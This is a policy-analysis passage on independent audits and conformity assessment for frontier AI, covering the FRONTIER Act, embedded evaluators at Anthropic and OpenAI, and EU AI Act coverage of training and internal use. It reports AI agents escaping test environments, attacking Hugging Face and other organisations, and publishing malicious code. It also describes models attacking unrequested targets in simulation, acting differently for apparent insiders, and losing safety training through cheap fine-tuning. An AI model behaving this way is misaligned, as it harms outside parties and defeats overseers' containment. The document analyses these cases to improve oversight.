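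Aircraft certification failed differently. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf while the manufacturers pay them. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX 8 in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash.

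In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know how much more. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the delegation system created conflicts of interest. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39% of the responding employees with delegated authority perceived undue pressure. These assessors had the access and expertise that outside AI auditors ask for, but they lacked independence.

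The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors. A law passed that December requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. Still, in January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the National Transportation Safety Board later called the FAA's surveillance of Boeing ineffective. The FAA had been issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX itself since 2019, and it began returning part of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

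New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, is the closest precedent for AI audits. Since July 2023, employers who use certain software to screen applicants must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The law sets no pass mark, so it lets an employer publish a poor result and keep using the software.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched for audits by 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The 373 employers for which they found no report did not necessarily break the law. It covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

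In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received two complaints in about two years, and three quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The Comptroller recommended better handling of complaints and more active enforcement. Most employers never showed that they had hired an auditor, so better auditors would not have solved New York's problem.

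### The American laws and proposals

Illinois has a binding audit law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The eighteen-month delay gives auditors time to hire and train, but developers may release several generations of models before the audits start.

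Two Californian bills from 2025 took other approaches. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register in which AI auditors would have to enrol, and a channel for reporting their misconduct. The register is a modest measure, but at present almost anyone can call themselves an AI auditor.

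The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four more sponsors from both parties. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's three groups of companies. A frontier developer is any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending.

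*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill published by Rep. Trahan's office, would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow it. The auditor and developer must not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee must not depend on the result. The audit resembles certification of a quality management system, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with the plan the company wrote.

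Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. These verifiers would have the harder task of judging whether the plan itself is good enough, both for models used internally and for those on sale. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a vaguer standard than 90 newtons or 90 answers out of 100. The bill leaves the choice of methods to the verifiers.

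The procedure would work like this:

1. The developer gives the verifier timely access, on request, to unredacted records, systems and staff. It may impose reasonable security rules, and the verifier must report any serious limits on its access.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment.
3. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate.
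4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The Under Secretary can review redactions that officials consider too broad.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The verifier cannot block a release, but the Secretary can suspend the development, release or internal use of a model by emergency order. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal requires a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day.

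Several of these rules would have helped in the older cases. The report goes to the government and the company at the same time, so managers cannot soften it first, as they might have at Boeing. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time. Large developers must register, and the government publishes the list, so a missing audit would be easier to notice than in New York. But the text provides for access "upon request", which is weaker than the unannounced visits the EU introduced after PIP, and the developer still selects its own verifier.

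The bill is not yet law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. If Congress passed the bill, compliance audits would begin a year after enactment, and verification would begin up to a year after the first verifier with spare capacity received its licence. The bill would also override state rules on third-party audits, including those in Illinois, so it could replace a law that has a fixed starting date with a scheme that has to wait for verifiers.

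*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body instead. It would be led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Such a body, funded by its members, would have little of FINRA's authority unless it could expel them and had a federal supervisor.

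| Arrangement | Binding? | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills from 2025 | – |
| FRONTIER Act | No, a bill in Congress | A year or more after enactment |
| White House accord | No, voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Hassabis's standards body | No, a proposal | – |
| METR at Anthropic | No, by agreement | Announced 15 October 2026 |
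| Four assessors at OpenAI | No, by agreement | Announced 16 November 2026 |

At the White House, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies committed to independent external auditors, but this oversight is voluntary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI later cited the White House commitment as one reason for admitting outside assessors.

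### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access much like an employee's. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators. They were to report incidents, examine how the company trains models and check whether it kept its safety commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day.

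OpenAI and Anthropic had both just had embarrassing failures. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a security test and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude models had also escaped from Anthropic's test environments into other organisations' systems. A laboratory that tests only the finished product would probably have missed both failures, since they happened before or outside any release.

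In difficult negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

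METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access and may publish without Anthropic's permission. Evaluators on the middle level may too, but they get less information. Those on the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started on the lowest level, reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

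The arrangement with Accenture is less reassuring. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named the consulting company as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, regardless of the quality of its staff.

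OpenAI's agreements cover more organisations but narrower questions. Most of the details below come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, which quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; to publish what an employee tells them, they need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
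| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes | Only that run in the first phase; a wider assessment of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

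The assessors can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, far more than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is not allowed to demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If the company refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal.

The assessors still do not have employee-like access. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises, as thezvi notes. That check was the first task on Amodei's list. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed,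 recalled outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in full. The three have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main complaint.

Both companies cite intellectual property protection as a reason for limits, and thezvi thinks this has kept them from fully honouring their promises even where they mean well. The concern is legitimate because an evaluator who sees several companies' training methods could leak them to rivals. Technical measures can partly address it. AVERI, an auditing institute founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has carried out a pilot audit. MINT Research reports that Google DeepMind staff wrote in an accompanying post that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". If that works generally, assessors could also keep their test questions secret from the provider.

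### Too few experts, too close to the companies

Outside assessors are scarce. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit work on its premises for two days, later extended to six. The three had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' reports often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident, according to Mother Jones.

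Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs someone for every role in the development team. Krywko interviewed him in September for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo also warns that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none if the auditor has no access to the people who can explain them. By his standard, six people at Anthropic are a start. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made the same point about METR's team and compared it with the large groups of examiners who work inside big banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Krell among several security vendors, who sell related services, but his point about the team's size is hard to dispute.

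Evaluators who work inside an AI company might also see better behaviour than customers would, if they use a company account. Transluce found in August that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The average effect was small, but the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company.

The second objection is capture, meaning that assessors come to serve the companies they should check. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to make friends at the Friday drinks and then find it difficult to criticise them. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that evaluators doing similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for entry-level jobs at Anthropic, which he has seen advertised at around $400,000 a year. He compares the arrangement with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books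 while earning large consulting fees from the company, until Enron collapsed in 2001.

METR gets much of this criticism. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that sceptics point to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic that would make METR unacceptable to competitors. The ties are a fair concern, but METR also said publicly that Anthropic's risk report did not support its conclusion, which a captured assessor is unlikely to have done. METR's bigger weakness is that it depends on access that Anthropic can end whenever it likes.

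Critics of regulation raise a third objection, that audits favour the companies already in the lead. David Sacks, a White House adviser, and the investor Bill Gurley have said that a slowdown arranged by the leading laboratories could lock in their lead. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group with different politics, shares part of this worry. In September 2026 it published a paper warning of capture and "regulatory moats", rules that big companies can easily meet but that keep smaller rivals out. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) summarises the paper, which Bogen co-wrote.

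High thresholds address the cost part of this objection. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up with less than $1 billion in AI spending would not need an annual audit, and only companies that spend ten times as much would need a licensed verifier. But thresholds do not help if the incumbents write the tests. People would be especially likely to suspect this of a standards body that grew out of talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and it would need members from outside the industry to dispel that suspicion.

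The CDT paper also criticises the scope of industry proposals, which mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act, which defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not meet that threshold. New York's law covers such harm, but the city barely enforces it.

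### Paying, choosing and punishing auditors

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which Duflo and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Normally each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true values were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

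Frontier developers could easily afford to pay into a common fund, which would remove the auditor's fear of losing a client. American financial regulation already works partly like this. After Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, funded mostly by fees from those companies. But the companies still choose their own auditors, so this remedy is only half of what the researchers tried in Gujarat.

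Random assignment would be harder to copy because it requires many competent auditors, and frontier AI has only a few. Repeating the measurements worked in Gujarat because a chimney's emissions have a true value, but two teams that disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks may both have done honest work. A regulator could still have a second team repeat the measurements that have a definite answer, such as the rate of dangerous replies, and compare the results.

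Liability would give auditors a financial reason to be careful, though the PIP case shows how uncertain that liability is. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud was discovered. The FRONTIER Act instead protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

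The practical reason for this immunity is that a six-person nonprofit could never pay for a disaster costing billions and probably could not insure itself against one. But the immunity also protects a verifier who was merely careless. A cap on damages, or liability limited to gross negligence, would keep some deterrent without driving away every qualified organisation.

The bill relies on licences instead. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that competition between licensed verifiers will improve their methods faster than lawmakers could rewrite a fixed test. That is plausible where failures come to light often, but catastrophes are rare, and a lenient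 verifier could attract clients for years before one exposed it. To find weak verifiers earlier, the government would have to repeat their work, and it would need its own experts to do so.

Someone must also act on what the auditors find. Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change a company's behaviour, and that companies should have a duty to fix the deficiencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has to answer the verifier's recommendations within two weeks, but the bill leaves the question of when corrections become compulsory to later regulations. The emergency order is available only when a catastrophe is imminent. Even Fathom, which applauded the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix deficiencies before that point.

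## When the check applies: before training, before release or after release

Product law places the main check just before sale, and the EU's AI Act mostly follows that pattern. For generative AI, a check at that point comes after the developer has spent months training, testing and using the model, so even an assessor with good access can arrive too late.

### One model in three products

Suppose an American company trains a language model and runs a general chatbot on it. A second company uses the model in software that ranks job applicants, and a third builds it into a medical program that reads patients' notes and suggests diagnoses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act regulates a model separately from the systems built on it, and that different companies may be responsible for each.

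The chatbot needs no conformity assessment, because the Act does not class general conversation as a high-risk use. Its provider must still tell people that they are dealing with AI and mark generated content in a form that software can detect. Legal 500 reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a clause forbidding high-risk uses does not keep a system out of the high-risk class if the company's own marketing promotes those uses. A provider that advertised its chatbot for sorting job applications would have to treat it as a hiring tool.

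The hiring tool is high-risk, but its maker assesses it. The Act exempts some software that performs only narrow procedural tasks, though never software that profiles people, as a program that ranks applicants does. As the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out, makers of hiring tools follow a procedure called internal control, which does not involve a notified body. Annex VI describes it in three steps:

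1. The maker verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to see whether the product meets the requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and so on.
3. It verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation.

The maker then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the product in an EU database. This closely resembles module A, which the toy company used. But the toy company could use module A only because cited standards covered every hazard, while the maker of a hiring tool may assess itself even if no standard exists.

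The Act is stricter about biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their makers may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards, and must otherwise go to a notified body. Only one AI standard has legal effect so far, and it covers only quality management. The delay in the other standards therefore currently leads to more outside review of biometric systems, but makes no difference to hiring tools.

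Lawmakers explained this leniency in the Act's preamble. They wrote that professional certifiers had experience mainly with product safety, so outside assessment of other high-risk AI should stay limited at least at first. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess hiring tools, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

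The medical program does need a notified body. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs a diagnosis in a class that requires outside assessment, and the AI Act then treats the AI as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus regulation, makes the AI requirements part of the existing medical assessment. The notified body also assesses the manufacturer's quality management system for AI and keeps it under surveillance.

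Under Annex VII, the notified body can examine the training and testing data, demand more tests or run its own. If these are not enough, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, the numerical values that training produces. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the manufacturer must retrain the system before applying again. Annex VII resembles module H1 in combining a quality system audit with a design examination.

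These powers suit a manufacturer that trained its own model. The company in the example cannot hand over parameters it never received or retrain a model that belongs to someone else. To address this, the Omnibus requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier promises the necessary information, technical access and assistance. It defines these only by reference to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a small manufacturer may have to negotiate with one of the largest companies in the industry over what the notified body can see.

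| Object | Assessment before sale | Assessor | Supervisor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | None | – | The AI Office, because one company makes both the model and the chatbot |
| Hiring tool | Internal control (Annex VI) | The maker | A national authority |
| Medical program | Medical device procedure with parts of Annex VII | A notified body | A national authority |
| Underlying model | None | – | The AI Office |

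If the American company sold the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would supervise that as well.

There may not be enough notified bodies for the medical route. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement from the association of medical notified bodies, predicted that designation under the AI Act might begin only in early 2027. The association expected bottlenecks and thought that missing standards would complicate each assessment. It was commenting on the political agreement. Under the final regulation, existing medical notified bodies may assess AI without a separate designation for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. But they must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for medical devices begin, so this relief mostly covers a period in which no manufacturer has to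 comply.

### The model's separate duties

Article 43 applies only to high-risk systems, so nobody certifies general-purpose models. The requirements for high-risk systems depend on an intended purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. The Omnibus also lets a state designate notified bodies only for AI in regulated products and for biometric systems, so a laboratory could not obtain a designation for general-purpose models alone, even if it knew how to test them.

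Under Article 53, the model's provider must document how it trained and evaluated the model, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ computing operations, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

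Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission is reviewing this threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on. It must also reduce risks that stem from the model's "development, the placing on the market, or the use", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* quotes the law. Because this includes development, the duty applies before the model is ready to sell.

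Article 52 also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Lawmakers reasoned in the preamble that developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they know before training ends how large a model will be. But the provider does not have to wait for an answer before it continues training or releases the model.

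### The research exclusion and internal use

The Act has two research exclusions, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer creates and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. The exclusions let a university or start-up experiment without first building a quality management system, but they also cover a frontier laboratory in the weeks when it knows least about what its new model can do.

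Lawmakers kept this approach in 2026, even for products they banned. The preamble to the Omnibus states that the ban on AI for making sexual images of people without their consent should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability. The ban applies when a company markets such a system, puts it into service without adequate safeguards, or uses it to make the images.

Between development and sale, there is often a long period in which the company uses the model itself. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, as Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes. That is as long as the pause the 2023 open letter requested. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers this period. His case for thinking that it does runs as follows:

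1. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service, and its definition of putting into service includes supply "for own use in the Union".
2. A company that gives its staff in Paris an AI assistant therefore puts a system into service, even if it never sells that system.
3. The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only the work before that moment.
4. The exclusion in Article 2(6) covers only systems made solely for scientific research, and a model that also helps the legal or personnel department has more than one purpose.

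The argument is harder to make for models than for systems because the Act mentions only placing models on the market, not putting them into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly fills this gap by treating a model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights, unless the model has systemic risk.

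Pistillo's reading is persuasive for an assistant that employees use in Europe, but much less certain for an unreleased model that helps researchers in San Francisco. The developer could argue that it has put nothing into service in the Union and that its researchers use the model only for research. Pistillo points out that the Act also applies where people in the Union use a system's output, but a court might not count code that stays in California until the next model is finished. California's SB 53 is clearer because it expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

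The Code of Practice covers more of a company's internal work than the Act's wording on scope suggests. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find those risks acceptable. Their reports to the AI Office must describe how they have used the model to develop or evaluate other models, and how they plan to develop it further over the next six months. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as one source of systemic risk.

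On paper, the Code therefore already sets a condition for continuing to train, though the company itself judges whether it has met that condition. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, on how a provider should divide responsibility among its staff. The Code requires separate roles for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking a risk. This separation may help a safety team object in time, but all four roles are inside the company.

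Legal oversight is weakest for a model that never reaches the market. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Withholding such a model is sensible, but makes it less clear whether European law applies. If OpenAI kept using the model internally, the people most exposed to its faults would be the company's own staff and anyone whose computers the model could reach.

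### Harm without a product

Galibert and Ribeiro propose checks on products, and some harms happen before there is a product. In 2026 this stopped being a hypothetical objection.

On 11 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test began attacking Hugging Face's computers. The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, which investigated independently, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

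Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

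On 20 September, an agent reached an outside chatbot during an OpenAI training run, and OpenAI stopped the run, the Press Trust of India reported, citing the company's account. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after these incidents (see the next section).

A certificate at the point of sale could not have prevented any of this, because the agents were still being tested or trained, and the AI Act exempts testing and training of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but the Act's drafters presumably had planned trials in mind, such as a hospital trying out new software. They are unlikely to have expected that agents in a closed test would reach the real world on their own.

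Theft of a model is another harm that can occur before release, and even during training, because a half-trained model may already be valuable. A thief who copies the files containing a model's parameters, also called its weights, can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to obtain them. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, but an assessor who examines only the finished chatbot would not learn who could copy the weights.

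Developers also use their models to build the next ones. Pistillo describes the fear that this could accelerate progress until people can no longer understand or audit the results. When he wrote in late 2025, OpenAI was aiming for an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

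An independent test gives reason for caution about such figures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. AI that does competent engineering under supervision could still speed up development considerably. But if an internal model writes poor safety tests for its successor, the successor may reach the outside assessor with misleadingly good results.

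### Moving the check earlier

Checks on finished products would miss these harms, but the definition of conformity assessment does not limit it to the moment of sale. Regulators in other fields check risky projects in stages. A company needs authorisation to test a new drug on people in the EU, years before it can apply to sell the drug. Under the traditional US procedure, a nuclear operator needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it.

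For a frontier model, the stages might be:

| Stage | Evidence an assessor could examine | What a refusal would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned computing power, forecasts from smaller models, security against theft | The start of the run |
| During training | Tests of saved versions, records of unexpected behaviour, containment | The rest of the run |
| Before internal use | Full tests, monitoring, limits on what the model can access | Work on the company's own systems |
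| Before release | Tests of the finished product and its safeguards | Sale or publication |

Assessors have the least evidence before training, when they can examine the data centre but the model does not exist yet. Developers can forecast some of a model's properties. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. But it acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to forecast, and unexpected abilities are the ones an assessor would most want to know about. A check before training can therefore show that the developer is ready to handle a dangerous model, but it gives little assurance that the model will be safe.

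Later stages provide better evidence, but gathering it carries risk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July also happened in tests. An assessor who demanded more hacking tests without first checking the test environment could cause another incident. Assessors should therefore certify the environment first. Checking that a test network is properly sealed is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe, and inspectors already make similar checks on laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

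Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that dangerous tests can be informative without affecting anyone's computers. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested it in a full simulation with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. The institute reported this on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI had begun to release the model. The result shows that an assessor can measure this tendency before release, but not how customers' copies behave, because the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A staged scheme could have required OpenAI to address the tendency before releasing the model.

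In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers be required to make a safety case partway through a training run, explaining why it is safe to continue given what the model can do so far. This would add an independent check only if someone outside the company could read the case, question the staff and reject it.

Staged checks would also lengthen training. If a developer stops a 90-day training run for five days at each of three checks, the run takes 105 days, a sixth longer, and expensive chips sit idle or do other work during the stops. The developer could instead continue training while assessors test a saved version, but by the time they finish, the model will have had another five days of training, almost 6% of the total. Assessors could reasonably accept this extra training early in a run and insist on a stop when a model approaches a dangerous ability.

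Some of the legal framework for earlier checks exists. The American FRONTIER Act would have verifiers look at models in internal use and let the government suspend development, but only in an emergency. In Europe, the Omnibus allows the AI Office to set up a sandbox in which companies could train and test certain systems under supervision before sale. Because participation is voluntary, the sandbox would help companies that want advice without restraining the others.

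### Updates after release

Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Changes that a system makes as it continues to learn are exempt if the maker planned for them and documented their limits from the start. For example, the hiring tool could adjust to recruiters' choices within those limits without a new assessment.

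The rule is harder to apply when the change comes from another company. If the American company updates its model, the hiring tool may rank the same applicants differently, even though its maker has not changed the tool's code. The maker remains responsible for the tool's compliance. It can protect itself by contract, for example by fixing the model version or requiring notice of changes, so that it can rerun its tests before accepting an update.

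AI agents make this worse because they adapt their plans as they work and may remember earlier tasks. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. A hiring agent that reads applications, arranges interviews and drafts rejections would need records detailed enough to show when its decisions began to change.

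The model itself is never certified, so an update does not require a new certificate. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model takes on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest applying those duties when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. This spares thousands of small companies a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

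### Incident reports and recalls

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. They generally have 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice sets similar deadlines for models with systemic risk. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes a model copying its own weights outside the company. But a deadline that runs from discovery is only effective if the company notices the incident. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to trace it to its own agents.

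The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026, 20 days after that attack ended. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first negotiate with the provider and can make its promises legally binding.

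The AI Office has stronger powers over the chatbot than over the model. The Omnibus lets the Office inspect a chatbot provider's premises, seal its records, and order it to withdraw the product. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the penalty could reach €5 million a day. The maximum fine for ignoring a request about the model would be larger, at about €1.1 billion, but the daily penalties add up for as long as the company refuses.

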